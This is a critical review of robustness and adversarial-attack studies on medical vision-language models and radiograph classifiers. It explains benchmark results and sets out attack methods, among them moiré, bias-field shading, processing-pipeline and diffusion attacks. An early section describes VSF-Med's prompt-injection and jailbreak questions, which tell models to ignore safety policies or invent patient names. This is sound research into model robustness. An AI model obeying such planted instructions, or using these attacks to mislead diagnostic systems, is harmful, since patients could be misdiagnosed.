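A tester can compare a classifier's probabilities before and after a perturbation, but a vision-language model returns text, so someone has to decide whether two answers differ in a way that matters. Some researchers use other language models to compare the answers. Others ask only questions with one right answer, such as whether the lungs are normal or diseased.

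### The VSF-Med pipeline

VSF-Med, the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan that supplied many of the pattern settings above, starts from 5,000 frontal chest radiographs in MIMIC-CXR, although another passage in the paper gives 3,500 cases. Its software turned these into more than 27,000 altered images and also produced about 3,000 altered questions, such as ones telling a model to ignore its safety policies or invent a patient's name.

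Sadanandan and Behzadan tested five models: LLaVA-Med 7B (2023), the chest radiograph model CheXagent 8B (early 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024), Llama 3.2 11B Vision (September 2024) and Gemma 3 4B (March 2025). They set the temperature to 0 and limited answers to 100 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude then rated every answer on the eight scales described earlier. To make the two judges comparable, the study standardised their ratings:

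$$z = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here $r$ is a rating, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that scale. Standardising removes the difference between a harsh judge and a lenient one, but it also hides the size of an effect in points. A rise of 0.9 standard deviations is 0.9 points if $s$ is 1, but 0.27 points if $s$ is 0.3. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report $s$.

| Category | Mean change, in standard deviations |
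|---|---|
| Persistence of attack effects | 0.899 |
| Prompt injection (obeying planted instructions) | 0.740 |
| Safety bypass | 0.631 |
| Text jailbreak (dropping safety rules) | 0.473 |
| Impact on medical decisions | 0.455 |
| Confidentiality breach | 0.412 |
| Misinformation | 0.309 |
| Visual jailbreak | 0.064 |
| Denial of service (refusing to answer) | 0.033 |

Only the visual jailbreak row refers specifically to images, and its change is tiny. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen answer to an attack would get a worse visual jailbreak rating than a randomly chosen ordinary answer 52% of the time, where 50% means no effect. The equivalent figure for persistence would be 74%.

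The table pools image and text attacks, and the study does not explain how it weighted them, so we cannot conclude that altered images hardly matter and altered questions matter a lot. Image attacks make up nine-tenths of the variants and would dominate a simple average. If only the text attacks raised the persistence rating, by $D$ points each, that average would rise by $0.1D$. The standard deviation would be at least $0.3D$, so the standardised change could not exceed about a third. The reported value is 0.899, so either the image patterns also raised the persistence rating, or the study gave text attacks more weight than their number would suggest.

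The small visual jailbreak figure is also weak evidence that the patterns are harmless. A grating contains no instruction, so there is little reason to expect it to make a model break its safety rules. It matters more whether a grating makes a model miss pneumonia. The misinformation and medical decision ratings might show this, but they again pool both kinds of attack. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives separate results for noise, checkerboards or moiré. The appendix only describes each pattern's purpose and shortcomings.

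### How far the judges agreed

VSF-Med gives two incompatible accounts of how well its judges agreed. Its methods section reports an average correlation above 0.82 on all eight scales, from 5,000 sampled cases, but its results section reports correlations from 0.22 for persistence to 0.76 for visual jailbreak. Standardising the ratings cannot explain the gap, because shifting or rescaling either set of ratings does not change the correlation.

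The choice between these accounts matters because at a correlation of 0.82, one judge's ratings account for 67% of the variation in the other's, but at 0.22 they account for only 5%. The results section also gives average differences between the judges of 3.06 to 6.32 "rating points", although two ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 can differ by at most 4. Perhaps those differences come from another scale, but the study does not mention one.

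If the lower figures are right, the judges agreed least on the largest effect in the table. An average over thousands of noisy ratings can still be precise, so disagreement alone does not make the 0.899 wrong, but it may be unclear what the ratings measure. Persistence means that an attack keeps affecting later answers, yet in the workflow the judges rate one answer per variant. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the eight scales as orthogonal, or independent, but report that misinformation correlates at 0.984 with text jailbreak and 0.967 with persistence. The judges may largely have been rating how bad an answer was overall.

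Another problem with comparing the models is that Sadanandan and Behzadan selected their text attacks by trying them on Llama 3.2 and keeping those that changed its output most. This tends to make Llama 3.2 look more vulnerable than the other models. Its average change was the highest, at 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. The size of its largest change, in persistence, is also uncertain, since it is reported as 1.29 in the abstract and 1.18 in the results.

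In the study's one worked example of an image attack, the reference answer places the tip of a feeding tube in the lower oesophagus. After the software hid data in the image's least significant bits, LLaVA-Med placed the tip in the right side of the chest, which in a real patient could suggest a dangerous misplacement. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the mistake to the hidden data, but they do not give LLaVA-Med's answer to the unaltered image. It seems likely that the model was already wrong, since hiding the data changed each pixel by at most one grey level.

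### Common artefacts on three kinds of scan

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, used a simpler measure. They picked 100 normal and 100 diseased images from each of three collections: brain MRI, chest radiographs and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. They asked models whether each image was normal or diseased and sorted the answers by hand.

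The experiment used five artefacts. Random noise, simulated patient movement and a bias field (a smooth drift in brightness across the image) alter the grey values, while cropping and rotation alter the geometry. Each artefact had a weak version, which partly obscured the image but left it readable, and a strong version meant to make diagnosis impossible. Cheng and colleagues set the strengths in advance, so the artefacts count as fixed patterns in this report. They did not measure how much even the weak versions differed from the original images, and they acknowledge that future work should.

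The tested models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024 versions), Llama 3.2 11B (2024), BiomedCLIP (2023) and MedGemma (2025).

| Images | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Relative change under weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.645 | −3.34% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 0.602 | −9.06% | 12.8% |
| Chest radiographs | 0.604 | −10.46% | 11.5% |

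A relative fall of 10.46% from 0.604 is about 6 percentage points. Half the radiographs were normal, so a program that always answered "diseased" would score 0.5. The fall therefore removed about 6 points of the models' initial 10-point lead over such a program.

Averages also hide large differences between models and artefacts. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, BiomedCLIP was the most accurate model on unaltered radiographs (0.760), but weak noise lowered its accuracy to 0.466 (95% interval 0.425 to 0.510), which is no better than guessing. Bortsova and colleagues' classifiers lost almost no performance under faint shuffled noise. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues' noise was visible and probably much stronger.

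The narrow interval suggests that BiomedCLIP failed by giving nearly all the noisy radiographs the same label. If it had been right on about 47% of both the normal and the diseased images, the interval would have been wider, running from roughly 0.40 to 0.54.

The mix of radiographs weakens the test. The normal and pneumonia images came from children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 images came from other public collections. A model could identify some of the diseased images by the patient's size or the style of the scan, without detecting any disease. Accuracy on clean images may therefore overstate the models' diagnostic ability, and artefacts may lower accuracy partly by disrupting these shortcuts.

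Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of naturally occurring defects in retinal photographs, using 100 good images, 100 poorer but readable ones and 100 unreadable ones. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower in relative terms on the poorer images than on the good ones. The two groups contained different photographs, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

### When an artefact raises accuracy

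Some artefacts improved accuracy on brain MRI. Weak cropping raised the accuracy of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 0.65 to 0.739, and a bias field raised GPT-4o's by a relative 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background and made the tumour larger in the frame.

Chance may also have contributed to Claude's gain of about 17 images out of 200. Even if cropping had no effect, two independent samples of 200 would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. The study's p-value of below 0.001 is probably too small, perhaps because the test treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as new data.

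GPT-4o's gain may come entirely from refusing fewer questions rather than from interpreting the images better. Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as mistakes, and some models answered more questions about the altered MRI scans than about the originals. If a model refuses 20 of 200 questions and would have got 10 of those right, answering all 20 raises its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

BiomedCLIP never refuses to answer, but weak noise also raised its accuracy on MRI, from 0.770 to 0.801. On the unaltered scans it found 95% of the tumours but, judging from its accuracy, also called about 41% of the healthy brains diseased. With noise, it found only 78% of the tumours and called about 18% of the healthy brains diseased. Its accuracy rose because it had been reporting too many tumours and the noise made it less likely to report one. The accuracy figures alone don't show that the share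 of missed tumours rose from 5% to 22%.

### How the question changes the result

The same model can look robust or fragile on the same images depending on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested one prompt that allowed only a label such as "normal" or "diseased", one that allowed an open answer, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On radiographs with simulated movement, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of the diseased cases with the label-only prompt and 33.1% when asked to reason. They attribute the general decline to refusals, which became more common when the prompt allowed an explanation. A refusal may be the responsible answer to a poor image, but the scoring counts it the same as a missed pneumonia.

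The prompt had the opposite effect on warnings about image quality. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of the very noisy MRI scans with the open prompt and 5.1% with the label-only prompt. This is expected, since the label-only prompt restricted the answer to a label.

The low average flagging rate, 11.5% on radiographs, should also be interpreted carefully. With the open prompt, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none of those with strong rotation. Failing to flag rotation is less serious than failing to flag noise, because a rotated scan keeps nearly all the original information and a radiologist could turn it back. Newer versions were not always better. With strong simulated movement in MRI, the June version flagged 82.5% of scans and the October version 62.9%.

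When MedGemma was asked to reason about unaltered radiographs, its conclusion contradicted its own reasoning in 20.4% of cases, and this rose to 42.7% with weak simulated movement. Comparing only the final labels would miss these contradictions, but a doctor reading the full answer would have to decide whether to believe the reasoning or the conclusion.

### How noise imitates disease or hides it

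Healthy lungs look dark on a radiograph, while pneumonia and many other diseases add white patches or a fine white network. Cheng and colleagues found that weak artefacts tended to make models detect more of the diseased radiographs but fewer of the diseased MRI and OCT images. They suggest that artefacts that whiten the lungs make a model more likely to report disease. In the Claude models, the artefacts raised sensitivity on radiographs but lowered accuracy, because they added more false alarms than correct detections.

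Noise can have this effect without brightening the lung on average. It replaces smooth dark areas with light and dark speckle. If a model was trained on few noisy radiographs, that speckle may resemble diseased lung more than anything else in its training data. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results.

Noise can also hide signs of disease, especially fine ones. Suppose a nodule measuring 20 by 20 pixels is 10 grey levels brighter than the lung around it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 30. That difference is lost in the noise at any single pixel, but averaging over the nodule's 400 pixels reduces the noise to 1.5 levels, so the nodule stands out clearly. A collapsed lung may show only as a thin line. If the line is one pixel wide, 50 pixels long and also 10 levels brighter, averaging along it reduces the noise only to 4.2 levels. The line is therefore much easier to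 miss than the nodule, even though both have the same contrast.

In a matching model such as BiomedCLIP, a small shift shared by all the images can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that for most radiographs, the cosine similarities to the captions "pneumonia" and "normal" differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. If noise moves every image 0.03 towards the "pneumonia" caption, the model labels all of them pneumonia, and its accuracy on a set that is half normal drops to 0.5. The direction of the shift depends on the captions and the type of scan, which may be why noise made BiomedCLIP report fewer brain tumours.

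*MedProbCLIP* (2026) also found that noise harms matching models. It tested models that retrieve the written report for a radiograph, using four perturbations (noise, blur, rotation and changes in brightness or contrast). Gaussian noise did the most damage, and all the models performed substantially worse even when it was mild.

On everyday and academic images, distortions other than noise seem to do more harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks image corruptions by the harm they do to general models that answer in text, including Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of InternVL3.5, all from 2025. On university-level questions with pictures, blur and resampling dominated the five worst corruptions for these three models, and Gaussian noise was not among the five for any model at any severity. A mask of grid squares, the corruption most similar to VSF-Med's grey tiles, was among the five worst for all three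 models at low severity, with losses of about 4 points. The two studies differ in both the images and the type of model, so it is unclear which difference explains why noise did more harm on radiographs.

### Why a model near chance shows little loss

A model that performs poorly on clean images has little accuracy to lose when the images are corrupted. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) provides an unusually clear example. Its benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five severities to five collections of medical images. The corruptions are Gaussian noise, impulse noise (scattered black or white pixels), motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. The paper also uses MedMNIST-C, an earlier benchmark built from lower-resolution medical images.

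All four models match images with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million ordinary pictures, while the other three were trained on medical data. The table gives the percentage of chest radiographs that each model labelled correctly, with the noise results averaged over the five severities. The models choose between normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia in MediMeta-C, and between normal and pneumonia in MedMNIST-C.

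| Model (year) | MediMeta-C, clean | MediMeta-C, noise | MedMNIST-C, clean | MedMNIST-C, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 37.5 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 47.5 |
| MedCLIP (2022) | 41.0 | 35.0 | 80.1 | 52.8 |
| BiomedCLIP (2023) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 52.6 | 38.4 |
| UniMedCLIP (2025) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.7 | 37.4 |

Three models scored exactly 37.50% on the 624 clean MediMeta-C radiographs. Each therefore got 234 right, which is also the number of normal radiographs in the set, so the models almost certainly called every patient normal. Noise could not lower BiomedCLIP's score because the model kept giving the same answer. Noise would also not affect the score of a model that answers without using the image, and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some models do this.

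MedCLIP on MedMNIST-C is the only entry in the table that clearly beats always answering "pneumonia", which would score 62.5%. It also loses the most under noise, more than 27 points. Motion blur lowered its score to 48.5%, while brightness changes left it at 78.7%. These are the most informative chest radiograph results in the benchmark because MedCLIP started far enough above the constant answer for a drop in its score to reflect lost skill.

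Imam and colleagues' main measure makes this harder to see. For each corruption they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for CLIP:

$$\text{CE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{CLIP}}}$$

A score below 100 means that a model made fewer errors than CLIP on the same corrupted images. MedCLIP scores 89.8 under noise on MedMNIST-C even though it lost about a third of its accuracy, because CLIP also did badly. The score compares models with one another and does not show how much accuracy each one lost. Imam and colleagues also report error on clean images, where MedCLIP scores 45.4, so readers can still see the decline.

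All these tests take their normal and pneumonia radiographs from the Guangzhou collection that Cheng and colleagues used. Yet BiomedCLIP's clean accuracy was 76% in their test, 52.6% on MedMNIST-C and 37.5% on MediMeta-C. The tests differed in their captions, image resolution, number of labels and added COVID-19 cases. Gaussian noise seems either to severely reduce BiomedCLIP's accuracy or to have no effect, depending on these differences. A robustness result is therefore hard to interpret without the model's clean accuracy and the score it would get by always giving the same answer.

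### Matching the strength of different artefacts

MediMeta-C sets severity levels separately for each corruption, so level 3 noise may look much worse than level 3 blur. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make artefacts comparable in *MedFM-Robust*. Their benchmark has 40 perturbations, of which 12 apply to any image and 28 imitate faults of particular scanners. For X-rays, they simulated scattered radiation, exposure errors and grid patterns.

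For each perturbation, software searched for settings that gave a chosen structural similarity (SSIM) to the original image. SSIM is 0.90 to 0.98 at level 1 and 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. The search did not use the model under test, so it does not favour settings that fool that model. However, its levels have the faults of SSIM, which drops much less for gradual shading than for noise. Some perturbations could not reach the highest level.

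Cui and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med (2023), GPT-4o-mini (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), MedGemma (2025) and MedGemma 1.5 (January 2026) on 500 samples per task. Gemini was the most accurate on questions about medical images before perturbation, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points after perturbation. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about 6 points from 50.0%, and MedGemma's fell by 3.1 points.

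Gemini's large loss is hard to reconcile with another result in the study. Motion blur and Gaussian blur, the most damaging perturbations, reportedly lowered scores by around 8 points each. But the losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma alone would put the five-model mean over all perturbations at about 9 points, even if the other two models lost nothing. The mean loss cannot exceed the loss from the worst perturbation, so the two figures must cover different models or severities. It would be unwise to treat Gemini as uniquely fragile until someone repeats the test.

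Results also depended heavily on the task. Captioning scores fell by less than 7%, but this is weak evidence that diagnoses would remain stable, because the scores measure how many words and phrases a caption shares with a reference caption. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" can therefore score similarly, although they have opposite meanings.

The losses were far greater when the models had to draw a box around a named structure or finding. MedGemma's success rate fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma 1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%. Compression artefacts and Gaussian noise caused the largest drops, about 33 points each. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the reference box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered, so a slight shift could turn a success into a failure. Cui and colleagues had trained these models specially for this task, and they attribute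 the fragility to that training. But they compare the results with those from different tasks that needed no such training, so the difficulty of locating things precisely could explain the fragility just as well.

Cui and colleagues pool the model results across types of scan, which is the main limitation for chest radiographs. They describe the effect of X-ray artefacts on question answering as moderate, but do not report accuracy separately for radiographs with grid patterns. That figure would be the closest available evidence on how a VLM responds to the grid lines that radiographers encounter in practice.

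### Tests on newer models

MedGemma 1.5, a small specialist model with 4 billion parameters, appears to be the only model released in 2026 with a broad published test of noise and other pixel-level artefacts on medical images. There seems to be no comparable test yet of how checkerboards or moiré on chest radiographs affect a large general model from 2026.

*MedQ-Deg* (2026) measures how lower image quality affects general models from 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.3 points on one group of medical questions but gained 2.3 on another, so the mixed pattern of losses and gains has not disappeared with better models.

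In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 (2026) by changing how images were presented without altering their pixels. They gave the models brain MRI slices from 90 patients and asked which of two kinds of tumour each patient had. The slices came from two types of scan, T1 with a contrast agent and T2 without one. The researchers then reversed or shuffled the slices, reworded the instructions, or swapped the order in which the instructions named the two tumours.

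| Model (year) | Flip rate, slices reversed: T1, T2 | Flip rate, tumour names swapped: T1, T2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 5.6%, 14.4% | 5.6%, 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 11.1%, 21.1% | 6.7%, 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) | 7.8%, 16.7% | 14.4%, 16.7% |
| MedGemma 27B (2025) | 23.9%, 48.9% | 59.1%, 67.8% |

These flip rates give a baseline for pattern tests. GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5 to 13 of the 90 patients although every pixel was the same, so a checkerboard that flipped 10% of its answers would have no more effect than a trivial change of presentation. Rewording a question about a chest radiograph or other medical image has a similar effect. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan, Behzadan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on its hardest questions, leading models typically change their answer for about one reworded pair in ten.

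Khoramfar and colleagues also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so the models had no basis for choosing a tumour type. The instructions allowed them to answer "unsure". GPT-5.4 did so for 73% of patients on the contrast scans and 90% on the others, while MedGemma 27B did so for only 24% and 72%. GPT-5.4 therefore still named a tumour type for more than a quarter of patients on the contrast scans. Its "unsure" rates are far higher than the 19% at which Cheng and colleagues' older models flagged ruined MRI scans, but MedGemma's 24% is only slightly higher. The comparison is loose, because missing slices are not the same as noisy ones and an explicit "unsure" option makes caution easier.

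## Optimised attacks that look like imaging artefacts

A visibly altered image may still pass inspection if the viewer takes the change for an ordinary fault of the screen, the scanner or the file transfer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists several conditions that an attacker might have to meet. An indistinguishable perturbation must be undetectable even in comparison with the original. A content-preserving perturbation can be obvious, as long as the image still shows the same thing. A non-suspicious input only has to look real. In one of the paper's examples, people illegally streaming a boxing match crop the picture or refilm a television screen to get past automatic copyright detection, and their viewers notice the change but tolerate it.

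An artefact-like attack on a radiograph has to keep the signs of disease intact and avoid suspicion, and it may fail at either. A radiologist who believes an artefact is genuine may still have someone investigate it. The grid-line complaint in *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, for example, came through a reporting tool in the hospital's image viewer that emails the medical physicists.

### The Moiré Attack

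Niu and colleagues alter a digital picture so that it looks like a photograph of a screen. Their software resizes the picture to fit a monitor and splits each pixel into a 3 × 3 block of red, green and blue subpixels, which darkens the picture. It then rotates the picture by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction and distorts it slightly, as a lens would.

The next step imitates the camera's colour filter, which lets each sensor pixel record only one colour. Moiré fringes appear at this step because the filter's grid overlaps with the subpixel grid. The software adds sensor noise to the recorded values, fills in each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours, and smooths the result.

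Liu, Shu and Wu (2018), in *Demoiréing of Camera-Captured Screen Images Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, had used a similar simulation to train software that removes moiré, because real screen photographs are hard to align with their originals. Their sensor noise was ordinary Gaussian noise. Niu and colleagues optimise the noise δ instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(g(x,\delta)),\, y\big)$$

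Here $g$ is the whole simulation, $f$ is the network, and $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. For a targeted attack, the software minimises the loss for the label the attacker wants.

The budget ε limits only the sensor noise. The fringes, rotation and darkening can change pixels by far more, so a budget of 4 out of 255 does not limit the total change to each pixel, as it would in PGD. Niu and colleagues consider such a limit unnecessary because people expect screen photographs to look distorted. They raised the budget to 32 and judged that the fringes still hid the noise, but they did not test this with other viewers.

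The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception-v3 network had classified correctly. The untargeted attack succeeded on all of them, even at a budget of 2. The targeted attack, which aimed for the label "hen", succeeded on 87.6% at a budget of 2, 97.0% at 4 and 99.5% at 8. The untargeted attack at a budget of 4 also fooled five other networks on 92.7% to 98.2% of the images. Four conventional attacks on Inception-v3 fooled those networks on only 12% to 31%.

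### The missing control

Niu and colleagues checked whether rotation and darkening could explain their results. Rotation alone changed 12.2% of the labels, and rotation with darkening changed 16.3%. They give no success rate for the simulated screen photograph without optimised noise, although their algorithm starts from that image and they could have measured its error rate. The Gaussian noise that Liu, Shu and Wu used would be another useful control.

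Suppose the attack fooled the network on all 100 photographs, but the fringes alone fooled it on 95. The optimised noise would then account for only five of the successes. The experiment would mainly show that the network misclassifies photographs of screens, which is a problem even without an attack.

The published tables allow a rough estimate of what the fringes do. In an appendix, Niu and colleagues ran the simulation first and then added noise from BIM, an attack that works much like PGD. Strong JPEG compression (quality 20) removes much of this kind of noise. It reduced the success of BIM on ordinary photographs from 98.9% to 28.6%, but on the simulated screen photographs it reduced success only from 99.8% to 85.7%. If the fringes fool the network on a share $p$ of images, and the surviving noise acts independently of them, then

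$$1-(1-p)(1-0.286) = 0.857$$

which gives $p \approx 0.80$. The same calculation for the other networks, where BIM had rates of 17% to 23%, gives 91% to 98%. Independence is only an assumption, and $p$ covers everything in the simulation, including blur and subpixel texture. Even so, the fringes are a more likely cause of the high transfer than the noise. Noise optimised on one network transferred poorly in the conventional attacks, whereas the other networks all received the same visible fringes.

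The targeted result is much better evidence that the optimised noise works, because fringes alone would be unlikely to make a network label 97% of varied photographs "hen". But Niu and colleagues report transfer only for the untargeted attack.

Niu and colleagues also photographed several kinds of display with three cameras, at angles from 30 to 145 degrees. They show some photographs that a network misclassified but give no error rate. An attacker cannot choose the noise in someone else's camera, and they acknowledge that a targeted attack may be difficult in practice. To use their method, the attacker would probably have to alter a digital file and pass it off as a photograph.

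### Does it carry over to radiographs?

Niu and colleagues report no results for the Moiré Attack on radiographs, and its fringes do not arise inside X-ray equipment. An X-ray detector has no colour filter, so this kind of moiré appears only when someone photographs the radiograph. Line patterns in the original image usually come from the anti-scatter grid.

Screen fringes would therefore look out of place in a hospital archive but normal in a messaging app. Phillips and colleagues built their collection of phone pictures partly because clinicians can share radiographs through services such as WhatsApp.

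A test on radiographs would also need to control for camera angle. *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos* (2022) cites evidence that distortion from a tilted camera is the main reason classifiers do worse on phone photos of radiographs. An experimenter would have to compare tilt alone, fringes alone, fringes with random noise and fringes with optimised noise.

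### Shading as a disguise

*Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that imitates a fault that occurs in X-ray equipment. Bias fields, the smooth drifts in brightness that Cheng and colleagues tested, can appear when the radiation is stronger on one side. The attack multiplies each pixel of a radiograph by a factor $B$, which is optimised to mislead a classifier.

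When they let every pixel's factor vary freely, the result looked like noise. They therefore described the logarithm of the field with a polynomial:

$$\log B(u,v) = \sum_{s,t} a_{st}\, u^s v^t$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the attack adjusts the coefficients $a_{st}$. It can also warp the coordinates slightly, which lets it change the shading more in one area than another. The optimisation penalises large coefficients and strong warping.

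Tian and colleagues tested three networks on normal and pneumonia radiographs. Before the attack, the networks were about 88% to 89% accurate. In white-box tests, the shading attack succeeded on 34% to 39% of images, while most of the noise attacks succeeded on all or nearly all. Each percentage works out to a whole number of images if the total includes only those the network originally classified correctly, so the success rates probably don't count existing mistakes as successes.

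The shading transferred better, fooling the other networks on 6% to 20% of images, compared with at most 2.5% for noise. Tian and colleagues suggest that smooth shading exposes weaknesses that the networks share. But their noise attacks transferred surprisingly badly given that they allowed changes of up to about 25 grey levels, since Bortsova and colleagues' transferred PGD attack did serious damage on radiographs at 2.6. Tian and colleagues ran the noise attacks with the default settings of a software package, which may have stopped at the smallest change that fooled the first network. The evidence that realism reduces success, from about 100% to under 40%, is therefore stronger than the evidence that shading transfers better.

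Much of the attack's success seems to have come from broad shading. When Tian and colleagues removed the lowest powers from the polynomial, white-box success fell to between 15% and 19%, and transfer success to between 2% and 5%. The smaller polynomial also had fewer coefficients to adjust, which may explain part of the drop.

### Three stages of image processing

Chest radiographs pass through several steps between the detector and a model, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, tried to cause errors by adjusting those steps. Their software imitates three stages. Acquisition multiplies the image by smooth shading, much as Tian and colleagues did. Reconstruction and display remapping changes the grey values:

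$$R(x) = Q_b\!\left(T\!\left(\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{x-c}{w}+\frac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

The innermost part is the contrast window, with centre $c$ and width $w$. Pixels with values outside the window become fully black or white. The curve $T$ and the exponent γ then lighten or darken the remaining greys, and $Q_b$ rounds them to $b$ bits. The third stage, delivery and export, shrinks the image, enlarges it and compresses it.

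The software can apply one, two or all three stages, always in that order, which gives seven combinations. For each image and each combination, it searches for the settings that push the model most strongly towards the wrong caption. The search either tries random settings or uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings based on earlier results. Both methods need the model's similarity scores but not its internals, so the attack is black-box. Chen and colleagues then keep the most damaging of the seven results for each image.

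Every altered image must have an SSIM of at least 0.90, or 0.80 in a looser version, both over the whole frame and within a mask that covers the body. The mask prevents a large black background from raising the score. If an image $x_{\text{shift}}$ fails either test, the software blends it with the original:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_{\text{shift}}$$

and uses the largest α that passes both.

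Chen and colleagues tested four models that match images with captions, using 100 diseased and 100 disease-free images of each kind. They selected the radiographs and brain MRI scans as Cheng and colleagues had. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Bayesian optimisation and an SSIM limit of 0.80, along with means calculated from the four models' results.

| Images and model | Unaltered | Acquisition only | Display only | Delivery only | Worst of seven combinations |
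|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs, BiomedCLIP (2023) | 64.0 | 61.0 | 33.0 | 60.5 | 24.5 |
| Radiographs, UniMedCLIP (2024) | 58.5 | 56.5 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| Radiographs, BMC-CLIP (2025) | 50.5 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 32.5 |
| Radiographs, RadCLIP (2025) | 85.5 | 68.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| Radiographs, mean | 64.6 | 58.4 | 40.9 | 51.8 | 31.9 |
| Brain MRI, mean | 79.5 | 71.9 | 57.8 | 66.8 | 48.9 |
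| Abdominal CT, mean | 53.9 | 50.1 | 36.4 | 43.8 | 25.1 |

With the stricter limit of 0.90, mean accuracy on radiographs was 41.4%. RadCLIP gives the clearest result because it was fairly accurate on the unaltered radiographs, and changes to the display settings alone reduced its accuracy from 85.5% to 40.0%. The CT results provide little evidence about diagnosis because the models were barely better than guessing on the unaltered scans, so the attack mostly changed guesses.

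Chen and colleagues conclude that chained stages do more damage than any single stage. Their method makes this result almost inevitable, because the last column reports the worst result from seven combinations for each image, three of which are the single stages. A fair comparison would give the full chain and each single stage the same number of attempts, without selecting the worst combination for each image.

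Chen and colleagues report a success rate for each combination, but these rates don't match the accuracies. Acquisition shading reportedly succeeded against BiomedCLIP on 73% of radiographs, although the model's accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 61.0% at the same settings. They do not state which images they counted.

On CT, the search for the most damaging shading raised BMC-CLIP's accuracy from 54.0% to 63.0%. Leaving the scans unchanged would have kept accuracy lower, so the search apparently did not include that option.

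The accuracies in the table also do not measure how ordinary image processing affects these models, because the search uses each image's correct label to select the settings that cause the worst answer. The random version also selects the worst of the settings it tries. To estimate the effect of normal variation between hospitals, Chen and colleagues would need to draw one setting at random for each image, without consulting the model.

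The processing may also hide the disease. For the mid-grey example patch in the SSIM discussion, which has a standard deviation of 10, an SSIM limit of 0.80 allows contrast to fall by 59% if the average brightness stays the same. A faint opacity could disappear in such an image, especially if the window also turns the surrounding greys fully white. Chen and colleagues describe their images as clinically readable but did not ask radiologists to read them.

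Chen and colleagues asked general and medical chatbots whether clinical equipment could plausibly have produced each image. The general models, from OpenAI and Google, did worse on the altered images than on the originals. Two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored zero on the altered images. Chen and colleagues call this a complete failure, but a model that accepted every image as plausible would get the same score. They also describe the alterations as clinically plausible, so accepting them may not be a mistake.

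### Radiographs redrawn by a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, published in August 2026, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues used one, Stable Diffusion, to redraw radiographs so that a classifier would misclassify them.

The process starts from a real radiograph. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers $z_0$, and the software adds random noise ϵ:

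$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value of $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model uses a text prompt to help estimate the noise, subtracts it, and turns the result back into an image. The prompt describes a chest X-ray of some pathology, with a placeholder that has no fixed meaning in place of the disease name.

The attack trains the part of the system that converts the prompt into numbers until the redrawn image misleads the classifier. It doesn't change the diffusion model or the classifier, but it needs the classifier's gradient, so it is a white-box attack. The diffusion model has learned what images look like, and the attack favours redrawn images close to the original, both of which help to keep the image plausible.

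Pal and colleagues tested three networks on one finding, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and on 15 findings together. They define a successful attack but do not report a success rate. They report AUC instead:

| Task and network | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
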